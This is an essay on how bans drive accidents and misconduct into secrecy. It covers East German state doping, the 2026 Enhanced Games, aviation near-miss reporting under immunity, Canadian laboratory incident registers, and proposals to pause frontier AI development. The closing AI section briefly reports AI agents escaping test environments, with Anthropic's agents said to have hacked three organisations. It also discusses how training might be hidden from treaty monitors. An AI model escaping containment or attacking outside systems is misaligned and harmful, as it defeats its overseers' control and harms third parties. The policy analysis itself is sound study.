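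East Germany's doping programme began with men in 1966. In 1968 a female shot-putter took two tablets a day for 11 weeks, and her throws improved by about two metres. In 1977 Manfred Höppner, the deputy director of the state's Sports Medical Service, told the Stasi, the secret police, that women gained the most from the drugs and that a first course worked especially well on juniors.

In 1974 the government brought the doping under a classified plan, number 14.25. Iron Curtain Project's *How East and West Germany abused and drained their athletes* estimates that it reached about 15,000 athletes. A secret 1988 report, transcribed in Gymnastics History's *You Don't Treat Children Like That* (2025), lists the organisations that worked on the plan, including a sports research institute, several institutes of the Academy of Sciences, two universities and the pharmaceutical industry. The doping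 control laboratory at Kreischa, which was supposed to catch athletes who used drugs, also did some of the work.

The doctors recorded serious side effects. Women's voices deepened and their body hair grew, and some athletes suffered liver damage. Some of the injuries required surgery. In 1979 the doctors began giving the women's gymnastics team, which included many minors, a steroid called mestanolone, even though they had reported that it was more masculinising than the drug they normally used.

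Many of the athletes did not know what they were taking. Coaches described the pills as vitamins. Trainers told young athletes only which colours of pill to take, according to Franke in the Los Angeles Times (1991). Some of the women must have known more, because they refused testosterone injections on top of the tablets.

Information about injuries therefore reached officials but not the injured athletes. Doctors wrote up the results in classified doctoral theses, which the Stasi guarded. In a lawful drug trial, side effects like these would have been grounds to warn the participants and perhaps to stop the trial. After 1989, many documents disappeared from official libraries. Some survived at a military medical academy, and Höppner sold some of the most incriminating to a magazine.

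### State secrecy and the sporting ban

As with Soviet biological weapons, the secrecy began before the ban. Sports authorities did not ban steroids until the mid-1970s, but East German doctors and coaches were already writing secret reports about them in 1973, and proposed the code name "supporting means". The government wanted medals for prestige, and they would have brought less of it if people had known how the athletes won them. Franke and Berendonk note that athletes and coaches in other countries also denied using steroids before anyone had banned them, because they wanted their results to look natural.

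The ban gave East German officials more to hide. They adopted the 1974 plan when drug testing abroad was improving, and some of their scientists worked on ways to pass the tests. A confession would have been embarrassing even before the ban, but after it the country could also have lost its medals.

Doping also spread to women's sport in West Germany and the United States from the mid-1970s, and athletes there hid it without help from a secret police force. So the ban and the wish to look natural are enough to explain why athletes conceal their own drug use. But officials could deceive thousands of children for years and classify the medical evidence only in a state that controlled the sports schools, the doctors and the press.

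In a speech to German athletics officials (*Doping in Geschichte und Zukunft*), Franke (1993) argued that doping is a fraud and can succeed only through secrecy. If he was right, athletes would still need to hide doping after the ban was lifted, unless spectators and rivals also stopped expecting them to be free of drugs.

### What users tell their doctors

An athlete with chest pains needs a doctor who knows what drugs the athlete has taken. In 2004 Harrison Pope, who also worked on the survey in Daegu and Doha, and his colleagues published a study of 80 American weightlifters, 43 of whom had used steroids. Of these users, 56% had never told any doctor about their steroid use, and two in five trusted their drug dealers' information on steroids at least as much as that of any doctor they had seen.

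Most people who lift weights never take a doping test, so sport's ban is unlikely to be the main reason that steroid users among them don't tell their doctors. American law forbids possessing steroids without a prescription, but what a patient tells a doctor would not normally reach the police. Users' low opinion of what doctors knew about steroids may have mattered more, and changing the penalties would not improve that opinion.

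The lack of evidence about doping's risks and users' reluctance to talk to doctors probably reinforce each other. *Cardiovascular Implications of the Enhanced Games*, a 2026 review, found that evidence on the heart risks of performance-enhancing drugs comes mainly from retrospective reports, small groups of patients and illicit use. Doctors can't give precise advice about a dose that nobody has studied, and users who get vague warnings have little reason to come back.

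The HAARLEM study in the Netherlands followed 100 amateur male athletes who had already decided to take steroids. The men obtained their own drugs, and doctors examined them before, during and after the course without punishing them or asking them to stop first. Scans of some of the men showed that their hearts pumped more weakly while they were on the drugs and recovered afterwards. The study shows that some users will come forward when they can do so safely, and that doctors can learn from them. But it had no comparison group of users without medical care, so it can't show whether the check-ups made steroid use safer. The men who volunteered may also have been more careful than most users.

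A larger Danish study is planned, with 800 current and former steroid users and 100 people who have never used steroids. DecenTrialz's *Prospective, Longitudinal Study on FItness DOping in DenmarK* describes follow-up through health registers every three years for 15 years. This follow-up could detect heart disease that takes more than a year to develop.

These studies concern amateurs, who have little to lose in sport. A professional who tells a team doctor about doping is telling someone who works for the team and may face penalties for helping. In Britain, many substances banned in sport are controlled drugs, and UKAD (2023), the national anti-doping agency, warns that support staff who help supply them can also be criminally liable.

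### Shorter bans for athletes who confess

The World Anti-Doping Code, which most international sports follow, offers shorter bans to athletes who cooperate. Under the 2021 edition, an athlete who confesses before receiving notice of a test, when there is no other reliable evidence, can have the ban cut by up to half. An athlete charged with a violation that carries a ban of at least four years gets a one-year reduction for promptly admitting it and accepting the penalty. An athlete who gives substantial assistance, such as evidence against a supplier or a coach, can have up to three-quarters of the ban suspended, and more in exceptional cases.

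These discounts work differently before and after an athlete is caught. An athlete whom nobody suspects, and who would face a four-year ban if caught, would still be banned for at least two years after confessing. Confessing is therefore the better choice only if the chance of discovery is above 50%. If the chance is 10%, the expected ban from staying silent is 0.4 years, so by Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning the ban after a confession would have to be about five months to attract anyone. The survey results suggest that most athletes who dope are unlikely to be caught, at least at any one competition.

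An athlete who has already failed a test has much less to lose by talking. Giving substantial assistance to investigators can cut a four-year ban to one year, and the evidence may lead to people whom no urine test would catch. In 2012 the United States Anti-Doping Agency built its case against the cyclist Lance Armstrong largely on testimony from former teammates. Several of them received six-month bans, while Armstrong was banned for life. But most of these riders had kept quiet for years and talked only after investigators had started asking questions.

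There is little evidence on whether the offer of a shorter ban brings in athletes whom nobody suspected. A count of reduced bans would not show this, since most of them could have gone to athletes who had already failed a test. The reductions reward information about who used or supplied drugs, not about illness, so an athlete with a damaged heart gets no further reduction for describing the symptoms to warn others. Other fields have safe harbours for people who report accidents, but nothing in the Code is designed to collect reports of side effects.

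### The case for supervised use

Some philosophers and doctors would let athletes use drugs openly under medical supervision. Demas (2026) opposes this but sets out their main arguments in *Watching risk*. The philosopher Julian Savulescu and colleagues argue that drugs could make sport fairer by compensating for differences in genetic luck. Others say that prohibition has failed and driven doping underground, and that competent adults should be free to accept risks they understand. A doctor who knows what an athlete is taking could also adjust the dose or stop the treatment at the first sign of trouble.

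Critics reply that more athletes would then use the drugs. How much this matters depends partly on how many already do. If 43.6% of the athletes in Daegu were doping, lifting the ban could multiply the number of users by at most 2.3, and total harm would fall even if every athlete doped, provided supervision cut the harm to each user by more than 56%. If only 21.2% were doping, the number could grow almost fivefold, and supervision would have to cut the harm to each user by more than 79% to ensure the same result. The case for lifting the ban is therefore stronger if the higher estimate is right.

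This calculation assumes that doses stay the same, but they might rise because athletes would no longer have to keep them low enough to pass a test. Permitting doping up to a legal dose limit would bring back the problem of enforcement, since athletes could secretly exceed it. Hu, Papamichalopoulos and colleagues (2026) make this point in *After the enhanced games*, arguing that permission moves the regulatory boundary without abolishing it.

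Athletes who prefer not to take drugs would also come under pressure to take them. Demas argues that once doping is allowed and rewarded, an athlete who declines it must accept losing to those who don't. Talented women in East Germany faced a harsher choice between taking the drugs and giving up competitive sport. Clean athletes already lose to rivals who dope in secret, as supporters of supervised use can point out, but the pressure is presumably weaker when most athletes obey the rules. An athlete under a ban can also refuse without seeming unprofessional.

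Testing seems to deter some drug use. Before 1989 officials tested athletes mainly at competitions, so an athlete could stop taking a drug in time to pass. Sports authorities then introduced some surprise tests during training, and the best results in women's throwing events fell sharply. Franke and Berendonk calculated that the winning shot put at the 1996 Olympics would have come only sixth in 1980. However, the East German doping programme collapsed at about the same time as the new tests arrived, so we can't attribute the whole decline to the tests.

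### The 2026 Enhanced Games

On 24 May 2026 a company called Enhanced held a competition in Las Vegas that allowed doping. Forty-two athletes competed in swimming, sprinting and weightlifting, and four said they had taken no performance-enhancing drugs. Under doctors' supervision, the others could use drugs that regulators had approved for some medical purpose.

In *Harm Reduction in the Enhanced Games* (2025), Chandler and Boardley compared the plan to a poorly designed drug trial without ethical oversight. The company later ran a formal study in Abu Dhabi with an ethics board's approval, and 36 of the athletes took part. According to the public register entry, *Impact of Medically Supervised Performance-Enhancing Substances (PES) on Elite Athletes*, participants could receive drugs for up to 25 weeks, followed by five years of health checks. The study's main purpose is to measure safety,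 and its sponsor is an Enhanced subsidiary.

Four days before the event, Enhanced (2026) reported that 91% of the athletes in the study had used testosterone, 79% human growth hormone, 62% stimulants and 41% EPO, a hormone that increases the number of red blood cells. The head of the company's medical commission said he was "very pleased" with the athletes' health. The company gave no figures for side effects and said it would not publish what each athlete had taken. It called the data "proprietary" and the basis of its "competitive moat", because it sells drugs and treatment plans to the public.

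Allowing doping therefore removed one reason for secrecy but left a commercial one, because a company that sells testosterone has an interest in playing down injuries from the drug. The company also can't be sure that it knows everything its athletes took. Hu and colleagues note that its public filings acknowledge limits on checking for drugs taken outside the supervised programme.

The arrangement is still far more open than East Germany's. These athletes were adults who agreed to take the drugs, the study is on a public register, and a safety board has access to the data. East German doctors deceived their patients on behalf of a state that wanted medals, so their record is a poor test of whether independent doctors could safely supervise doping in willing adults. UT Austin Liberal Arts' *The "Enhanced Games"* nevertheless cites that record as proof that medically supervised doping has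 never been safe. It also objects that the company has not named most of the doctors who treat the athletes, which makes their independence hard to judge.

*Enhanced but not superior* (Azevedo, Coutinho and colleagues, 2026) found that athletes on drugs performed on average 2.9% worse than their previous personal bests. The only world record came from a swimmer wearing a type of suit that official competitions prohibit. The athletes were on average more than six years older than when they had set their personal bests, and nobody knows how they would have done without the drugs, so these results don't show that the drugs were ineffective.

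The event may still attract more athletes. The swimmer Hunter Armstrong, who competed without drugs, said afterwards that eight members of the national team had asked how to enter the next one (Stewart, 2026, *Hunter Armstrong On Racing Clean At Enhanced Games, Getting Paid*). They may have wanted the prize money rather than the drugs, since the rules let athletes compete without taking any.

The study is due to finish in March 2033. Enhanced says it will apply what it learns from the athletes directly to the treatments it sells, so customers may be using those treatments for years before anyone outside the company can examine the long-term results.

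## Accident reporting under immunity and under licence

A pilot who reports a near collision was usually doing something lawful at the time, unlike an athlete with a side effect from doping. Aviation regulators have repeatedly changed what pilots stand to lose by reporting, and these changes test the reporting inequality more directly than any ban. Reports seem to have risen when regulators promised not to punish people, but other things changed each time too. Canada's licensed laboratories, which are legally required to report accidents, and surveys of hospital and laboratory staff show how much people report when their work is legal.

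### An early promise of immunity

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, learned before 1968 that many near collisions went unreported because the people involved feared punishment for breaking flight rules. In 1968 it promised to take no action against anyone involved in a reported near collision, even if the report revealed a violation. The FAA planned to keep this policy for one year, but its *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) extended the policy to the end of 1971.

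Eisenbraun (1980) writes in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* that reports fell dramatically once the FAA withdrew the immunity, and that the agency abandoned the scheme because it was learning so little. This is weaker evidence for immunity than it seems, because it comes from a 1979 congressional hearing where the heads of pilots' and controllers' organisations were defending a later immunity. Eisenbraun gives no yearly counts. He writes that the immunity lasted about a year, but the FAA's circular shows that it was due to last four, so any decline in reports before 1972 happened while the FAA was still promising not to punish anyone.

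Reporting schemes can also end for other reasons. According to the FAA, the Civil Aeronautics Board, a separate agency, gave up an earlier voluntary scheme because its near-miss reports had become repetitive after three years.

### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a Trans World Airlines jet crashed into a mountain in northern Virginia, killing 92 people. *Early Warning* recounts that another crew had misread the same chart six weeks earlier and descended too soon, but they were flying in clear weather and saw the mountain in time. Their mistake became widely known only through the inquiry into the crash.

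In April 1975 the FAA started a programme to collect reports of such mistakes and offered to waive punishment for people who reported them. Most aviation organisations opposed it. They believed the FAA had manipulated or left out data in its earlier study of near collisions, and they did not trust it with more. A year later the FAA arranged for NASA to receive the reports instead. NASA was already studying human error in flying and had no power to punish pilots. The programme became the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which still exists.

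Reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over, according to testimony at the 1979 hearing. The FAA's own programme had already offered to waive punishment, so immunity alone can't explain the rise. R, the penalty for reporting, depends on what people expect to happen to them, so a promise from an agency they distrust may not lower it much. But the organisations that had opposed the FAA's programme now also urged their members to report. They had seats on a committee that advised NASA, and the FAA has since called this committee a major factor in the system's success.

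In the system's early years, NASA staff first checked each report for evidence of a crime or an accident. An analyst could telephone the reporter for more detail, then removed the strip with the reporter's name and anything else that might identify the people involved, usually aiming to finish within 72 hours. NASA sent the strip back to the reporter as proof of filing and destroyed the original form after 45 days. By 1979, NASA had received more than 17,000 reports without a breach of confidentiality.

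Under the original terms, a report filed within five days protected everyone involved in the incident from FAA discipline, including people who had not filed one. This protection did not cover accidents or crimes. NASA forwarded reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board and reports of crimes, such as smuggling, to the Justice Department, with the reporter's name. In cases of recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct, the FAA could not use the report but could still punish the pilot using other evidence.

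Excluding accidents does little harm in aviation, because a crashed airliner is hard to hide, but the crew may be the only people who know about a near miss.

Billings, who managed the project at NASA, counted 1,464 reports in its first three months. By 1979 the project was receiving more than 5,000 a year, compared with the 2,000 its designers had expected, and about 70% of the reports concerned human error. One pilot wrote that a controller near Las Vegas had cleared him to descend to 3,500 feet on a moonless night, in an area where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. It was the second report of this kind. NASA alerted the FAA, which changed its procedures there.

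### What immunity cost the regulator

In March 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, announced that he would end the immunity but keep the reports anonymous. A pilot who filed a report would then face punishment if the FAA learned of the violation from someone else. Bond said that the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, but that the immunity had prevented another 116. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation.

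The airline's advice made sense because a pilot lost nothing by filing a report, and filing cancelled any penalty if the FAA heard about the violation from another source. Full immunity encourages reporting but sacrifices some deterrence, which the reduced penalty that Kaplow and Shavell proposed does not.

People disagreed about how much deterrence the FAA had lost. John Burton, the congressman whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, found that about 28% of the blocked cases had lapsed because the FAA had not asked NASA within 45 days whether anyone had filed a report. In another 40%, he found shortcomings in the FAA's equipment or procedures. NASA's staff examined about 3,300 of the FAA's inquiries from 1978 and found a matching report for only 175. In 21 of these, the immunity did not apply, and FAA staff seemed not to know that they could still act.

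Bond settled for a compromise under which, from 1979, the FAA protected only the person who filed the report. That person had to file within ten days and have no earlier violation on record since the programme began. The FAA could now formally find a violation, but it would not fine the reporter or suspend their certificate. A new regulation also barred the FAA from using the reports as evidence, except those about accidents and crimes.

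Reporting grew after the compromise narrowed immunity, which shows that broad immunity was not essential to keep people reporting. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) puts the total at about 32,000 reports a year by the late 1990s, roughly six times the 1979 level. If air traffic grew by 5% a year, it would account for an increase of about two and a half times. Some of the rest may be due to the compromise itself, because once a report protected only the person who filed it, each pilot and controller in an incident had a reason to file separately, as Eisenbraun predicted. The growth in reports therefore doesn't show how many more incidents NASA was hearing about.

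### What a count of near misses measures

Even a count of near collisions depends on how an agency collects its reports. In 1981 the government fired about three-quarters of its air traffic controllers after a strike. The FAA then often cited a fall in reported near collisions as a sign that flying was as safe as before. Moore (1987) recounts in *Aviation Safety* that a consumer group obtained the original reports from three of the FAA's nine regions and found many that had never entered the national database. The FAA later raised its count for 1983 from 286 to 475 and its count for 1984 from 299 to 589. Pilots had reported these incidents, but the FAA had failed to investigate some of the reports or to send them to its headquarters.

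After the FAA changed its procedures, it recorded 758 pilot reports of near collisions for 1985. Pilots could report an encounter at any distance if they thought it was a near collision, so the reports included harmless encounters as well as narrow escapes. There were 24 actual mid-air collisions that year, the second-lowest total in twenty years, and none involved a scheduled airliner.

Such counts are more useful when they are always collected the same way. GAO's *Near Mid-Air Collisions* describes a comparison around Los Angeles in which near collisions decreased after the FAA redesigned the airspace. A simple before-and-after comparison doesn't work for a new immunity, because the immunity is meant to change how people report.

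### Just culture in Denmark and the European Union

In aviation, a just culture is one in which people can report honest mistakes without fear of punishment but know which behaviour is unacceptable. *Trust, but Verify* (Snyder, Wentzel and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a compromise between blaming individuals for every mistake and blaming the system even for misconduct. It has been part of the FAA's enforcement policy since 2015. An inspector who finds an honest mistake must still make sure the underlying problem is fixed.

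In 2001 Denmark passed a law that protected pilots and air traffic controllers who reported an incident within 72 hours, unless it involved an accident, sabotage or substance abuse. The figures usually quoted for Danish air traffic control are about 15 reports in the year before the new system and more than 900 in its first year. The number of incidents cannot have risen sixtyfold in a year, so most of the increase must have come from better reporting.

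The law removed punishment, but it also made reporting compulsory and failure to report an offence. In the inequality, it both lowered R and raised C, the penalty for concealment, and either change could have produced more reports. Controllers may also have started to report minor events that nobody had previously thought worth recording.

The European Union took a similar approach in a regulation that has applied since November 2015. Aviation staff must report specified safety events within 72 hours. Governments generally may not bring proceedings over an unintentional breach that they learn of only through such a report, and employers may not penalise staff for it. These protections do not cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. They also leave national criminal law in place, so a pilot or controller may still fear prosecution after a fatal accident.

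### Canada's licensed laboratories

Canada requires a licence for almost all work with human pathogens and toxins, except the least dangerous ones. Licence holders must report incidents to the Public Health Agency of Canada, which has run a national register since December 2015. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) analysed the register's first seven full years.

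| Year | Active licences | Exposure incidents | Other incidents | Exposures per 100 licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 835 | 43 | 51 | 5.15 |
| 2017 | 905 | 42 | 63 | 4.64 |
| 2018 | 985 | 93 | 70 | 9.44 |
| 2019 | 996 | 61 | 63 | 6.12 |
| 2020 | 999 | 39 | 27 | 3.90 |
| 2021 | 1,027 | 44 | 33 | 4.28 |
| 2022 | 1,048 | 39 | 48 | 3.72 |

In an exposure incident, somebody comes into contact with, or close to, a pathogen or toxin in a way that could make them ill. The 361 exposure incidents involved 781 people, about three-quarters of them technicians. Eight people had a confirmed infection and 17 a suspected one. The most common problems included errors in procedure and needles or other sharp objects. The laboratories themselves rated 84% of these incidents as minor or negligible.

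The register is further evidence that published accounts miss many infections. The worldwide count by Blacksell and colleagues averages about 14 infections a year. Canada, with about 0.5% of the world's population, recorded between three and four a year, including suspected cases.

Reported exposure incidents more than doubled in 2018. Balbontin and colleagues could not tell whether laboratories had more accidents that year or reported more of them, perhaps because staff had become more aware of the register. The share of incidents rated minor was also unusually high in 2018, at 57%, compared with 48% over the whole period. One would expect this if laboratories had begun to report small accidents they used to ignore, but it isn't proof. The fall in 2020 is also hard to interpret, because the pandemic closed some laboratories and kept others busy with COVID-19 tests.

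Inspectors can check for missing reports only by comparing the incident records that laboratories must keep with the reports the agency received. This makes them more likely to discover an accident that someone recorded but never reported, but it can't reveal accidents that nobody recorded. The agency has not been able to estimate how many unrecorded accidents there are.

In most of the incidents without an exposure, a laboratory found that it possessed or had produced a pathogen its licence did not cover. A hospital laboratory might, for example, grow an unexpected bacterium from a patient's sample. These reports matter for the argument about bans because the laboratory is admitting to having something it was not allowed to have. Canadian laboratories file dozens of such reports a year. The law treats accidental possession as an incident to report and correct, and the agency says it normally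 seeks cooperation before turning to penalties.

### How much goes unreported in lawful work

Canada can't measure its missing reports, but researchers elsewhere have asked workers directly about accidents. Lessa, Succi and da Silva (2025), in *Evaluation of underreporting occupational accidents among workers who handle laboratory animals*, studied staff at an institute in Rio de Janeiro that breeds animals for research. The workers described 29 accidents from 2014 to 2019 and believed they had reported 18 of them. The researchers found only 16 in the official records, although Brazilian law requires people to report accidents at work.

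Of the 14 workers who explained why they had not reported an accident, eight said it was minor. None of the five scratches was in the records, even though a scratch from a laboratory animal can pass on an infection. Only 53 of the 134 workers took part, and they were volunteers recalling events up to six years old, so the true share of missing reports could be well above or below 45%.

Fear mattered more in a larger study of nurses. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses*, surveyed 872 of the 1,110 eligible nurses at an infectious disease hospital in eastern China. The nurses recalled 747 needlestick injuries and other exposures to blood or body fluids over the previous year, and had not formally reported 373 of them. Among nurses who had left at least one exposure unreported, 45% said fear of blame had strongly influenced them,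 and 42% said the same of fear for their appraisal, contract or promotion. Only 22% said they had been strongly influenced by thinking the risk was negligible.

When asked for their single main reason for not reporting, nurses most often said that the process was too long or complicated. About 42% of all respondents knew the reporting procedure only vaguely or not at all, and those nurses were more likely to leave an exposure unreported. Promising immunity would do little to increase reporting among people who don't know how to report.

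Nearly half of the nurses who had failed to report an exposure received no advice, tests, treatment or counselling after any of their exposures that year, compared with fewer than 1% of those who reported everything. Some may not have needed any. The survey relied on memory and covered a single hospital at one point in time, so it can't show that a no-blame policy would have changed what the nurses did. Still, 59% of those who under-reported thought it would help. The rate of under-reporting was not unusual, as Tang and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 41 studies which estimated that health workers leave about 60% of needlestick injuries unreported.

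A ban should therefore be compared with a legal system that already misses perhaps half of minor accidents. If a lawful field reports half of its accidents and a banned field reports none, the ban prevents reports of half the accidents, not all of them. That share may be higher for serious accidents, because people seem to report those more readily when the work is legal. In the Chinese hospital, nurses who reported everything were more likely than the others to have had their latest exposure from a patient with a known infection.

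### Just culture for pathogen research

After the American laboratory accidents of 2014, government advisers recommended a reporting system for dangerous pathogens modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Haines and Gronvall (2023), in *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity*, checked the status of this and 32 other recommendations and found that nobody had created the system by 2022.

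Snyder and colleagues have revived the idea as part of a broader plan. They want the government to treat most breaches as problems to fix, with penalties for people who refuse to correct them, repeat them or act recklessly. Laboratories could report accidents and near misses to a national system without punishment, and could do so anonymously. They could also ask the government for advice on a difficult experiment and would have legal protection if they followed that advice. Officials would visit laboratories and attend conferences to hear what was going wrong and explain the rules.

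The plan borrows from Canada's regulator as well as the FAA. Snyder and colleagues point to falling accident rates in American aviation as evidence for just culture, but aircraft, training and navigation equipment have also improved. They acknowledge that their proposals are a first attempt and need testing with the people who would have to use them.

One difficulty is that the protection does not cover negligence. The original terms of the Aviation Safety Reporting System excluded only gross negligence, and even then the FAA could not use the report itself. Most known laboratory infections come from staff errors in following procedures, and a lawyer could call many of these negligent. A technician who doesn't know how officials will classify her mistake can't be sure that reporting it is safe.

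Laboratory workers also need protection when they report accidents, which ASRS excludes. A laboratory infection can look like ordinary flu, so a researcher may be able to hide it, whereas an airline could not hide a crash. A laboratory system with the same exclusion would protect a researcher who reported a broken glove, but not one who reported an infection that resulted from it.

### Immunity when the work itself is illegal

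If a pilot smuggling drugs nearly hit an airliner and reported it to NASA, the report would go to the Justice Department with the pilot's name on it. The director of a banned laboratory would be in the same position, because reporting an accident would also reveal the offence.

Immunity for the accident alone would barely help. In the earlier example, the penalty for reporting was 1 for a lawful laboratory and 10 for a banned one. If the accident accounts for 1 of the 10, forgiving it leaves a penalty of 9, still far above the director's expected penalty of 2.4 for hiding it. The government would also have to forgive most of the punishment for the banned work, and Canada's treatment of accidental possession shows only that this is possible when the breach was unintended. A licensed laboratory can get rid of the unexpected bacterium and carry on, whereas a secret laboratory that reported an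 accident would have to close.

A government could instead let an independent body collect accident reports from laboratories doing banned research and keep the laboratories' names secret. Anonymity works in aviation partly because thousands of crews fly similar aircraft on similar routes, but a description of an unusual modified virus might identify the only laboratory able to make it. The body would also have to stay silent about a laboratory that was still endangering its neighbours. The Dutch doctors who monitored steroid users could accept a similar arrangement more easily because the drugs mainly threatened the men who took them.

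Immunity is more practical for people who cross into banned work by mistake, such as a virologist whose virus unexpectedly becomes more transmissible. Like a pilot who misreads a chart, she was doing permitted work until then. A promise not to punish her for reporting late would not protect anyone who had set out to break the ban. The American policy of July 2026 makes no such promise.

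## Proposals to pause AI development

In 2026, no American law banned training powerful AI models, but OpenAI twice halted some of its training after its systems got out of their test environments. OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when to resume. Most people who call for a pause want a longer one that companies could not end on their own. Critics answer that such a pause would move the work and its accidents to secret laboratories or less careful countries.

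Companies train a model, the program behind a chatbot, by using thousands of specialised chips to adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model does well at its tasks. An agent is a model that can also act, for example by running code or using websites. Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given time.

### Who would stop the work and who would check

A company can promise to pause its own AI development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a policy from April 2025, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities such as hacking. If a model in development reaches the highest threshold, called Critical, OpenAI has promised to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends safeguards, top management can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The policy is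 public, but outsiders largely depend on OpenAI to tell them when a model has crossed a threshold.

A company that stops alone may lose ground to rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had discussed a coordinated voluntary pause with staff that September. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the frontier companies had already signed a joint letter about "pacing" their work, but that neither OpenAI nor its rival Anthropic was stopping. Altman's support for a slowdown then helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit, presumably because competitors who agree to hold back can look like a cartel.

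A national halt would take the decision away from the companies. President Trump has ruled one out, telling reporters in September 2026 that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Four nonprofit groups are now seeking one through the courts. On 12 November they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco under California's unfair competition law. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want a judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to bar AI systems from researching such systems on their own. A company that defied such an order would be in contempt of court, but the order would not bind developers the groups had not sued. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reported that no court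 had ruled and no defendant had responded by the day after the filing.

Plans for a worldwide halt date back to at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, published a more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental tasks, until someone knows how to build it safely. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training several well-known models of 2025 took only four or five times the upper limit.

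The draft would also require anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations at half their rated speed. Governments would also ban some research, because better methods can produce a more capable model from the same chips.

The United States and China would run the agreement through a council on which each had a veto. A technical body would track chips, and governments would interview researchers, run whistleblower programmes and carry out inspections at short notice. Penalties would start with diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and countries could then disrupt a project by other means.

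The draft treaty treats any unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. An engineer who reported exceeding a limit by mistake would therefore appear to be confessing to the treaty's worst offence. The 1963 nuclear test ban had a similar flaw, and Soviet diplomats denied even radioactive leaks that the Americans had detected. Moscow faced little penalty for false denials, whereas a government caught lying under the draft could face sanctions, so C, the penalty for concealment, would be higher. The draft includes a process for settling disputes before anyone takes forceful action. A rule modelled on Canada's treatment of laboratories that find a pathogen they have no licence for would be a useful addition.

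An AI pause controlled by two rival governments would have a precedent in the nuclear test ban. The United States and the Soviet Union kept quiet about each other's radioactive leaks, partly because both wanted to continue testing. Two governments that had really stopped training frontier models would have less reason to keep quiet, but either might still overlook the other's violation to save the treaty.

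### The case that a pause would backfire

Nora Belrose, a researcher then at the AI nonprofit EleutherAI, published *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* in September 2023, six months after an open letter called for a six-month halt to training the most powerful models. Belrose argued that any pause governments were likely to adopt would leave out some countries, and predicted that illegal laboratories would appear in the countries that paused and would care less about safety than legal ones. The least cautious researchers would join laboratories elsewhere, and other governments would use the time to catch up. Safety research would suffer because researchers learn from working with the newest models. Progress might jump when the pause ended, because chips would have kept improving during it.

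Supporters of a halt now partly accept the argument that a pause would let competitors catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Trump also invoked competition in September, when he said that the United States was "leading China by a lot" and would stay ahead. According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI said that its own pauses put it at a competitive disadvantage and proposed that all developers prove their safeguards before passing agreed limits. It has not settled on those limits.

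The best historical support for Belrose's argument is that the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after agreeing to ban such weapons. But that ban, the Biological Weapons Convention, had no inspectors, whereas verification is central to the draft by Scher and colleagues.

Martin Cline's trip to Israel and Italy is a weaker comparison, because a doctor can carry a gene therapy abroad, whereas a frontier developer would have to find or build a data centre there. But AI development can shift abroad without anyone moving, because capable rivals already exist in China. An American pause would put them in the lead, which would make the world more dangerous only if they are more reckless than the companies they overtake, or would become so once ahead.

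The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Chinese developer Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, but that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test only from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot then released the weights for anyone to download. American companies can hardly claim to be careful, since Anthropic has admitted that its agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations.

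People who favour slowing down reply that slower open work may be safer than open work at full speed, which leaves no reason to hide. Altman and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, have called for a slowdown so that safeguards can catch up. A partial pause can also let safety research continue. During its August pause, OpenAI gave safety work priority in moving to its new, more secure systems. The draft treaty would let researchers keep studying existing models, although Belrose might answer that lessons from old models won't always apply to new ones.

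### How far AI work can be hidden

The other reply to Belrose is that frontier training is too big to hide. To perform 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the draft treaty's limit, in 100 days, a laboratory would need about 23,400 H100 chips running at half their rated speed. Each chip draws about 700 watts, and cooling and other equipment roughly double that, so the site would use some 33 megawatts, as much as about 27,000 American homes. Chip suppliers and the local power company would know about it, and the waste heat might show up on satellite images.

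Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so Scher and colleagues propose tracking new ones from the factory. Chips already sold would be harder to find. The researchers reject voluntary registration because each superpower would assume that the other was hiding some of its chips. Inspectors would also need physical access to the chips at first, because methods for checking a chip's activity remotely are at an early stage.

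Nuclear monitoring is a poor guide to monitoring an AI pause, because training a model releases nothing that drifts across a border. From outside, a data centre training a new model can look much like one running an old model, just as a weapons laboratory growing anthrax can look like a vaccine laboratory. Data centre inspectors do at least know which building to visit.

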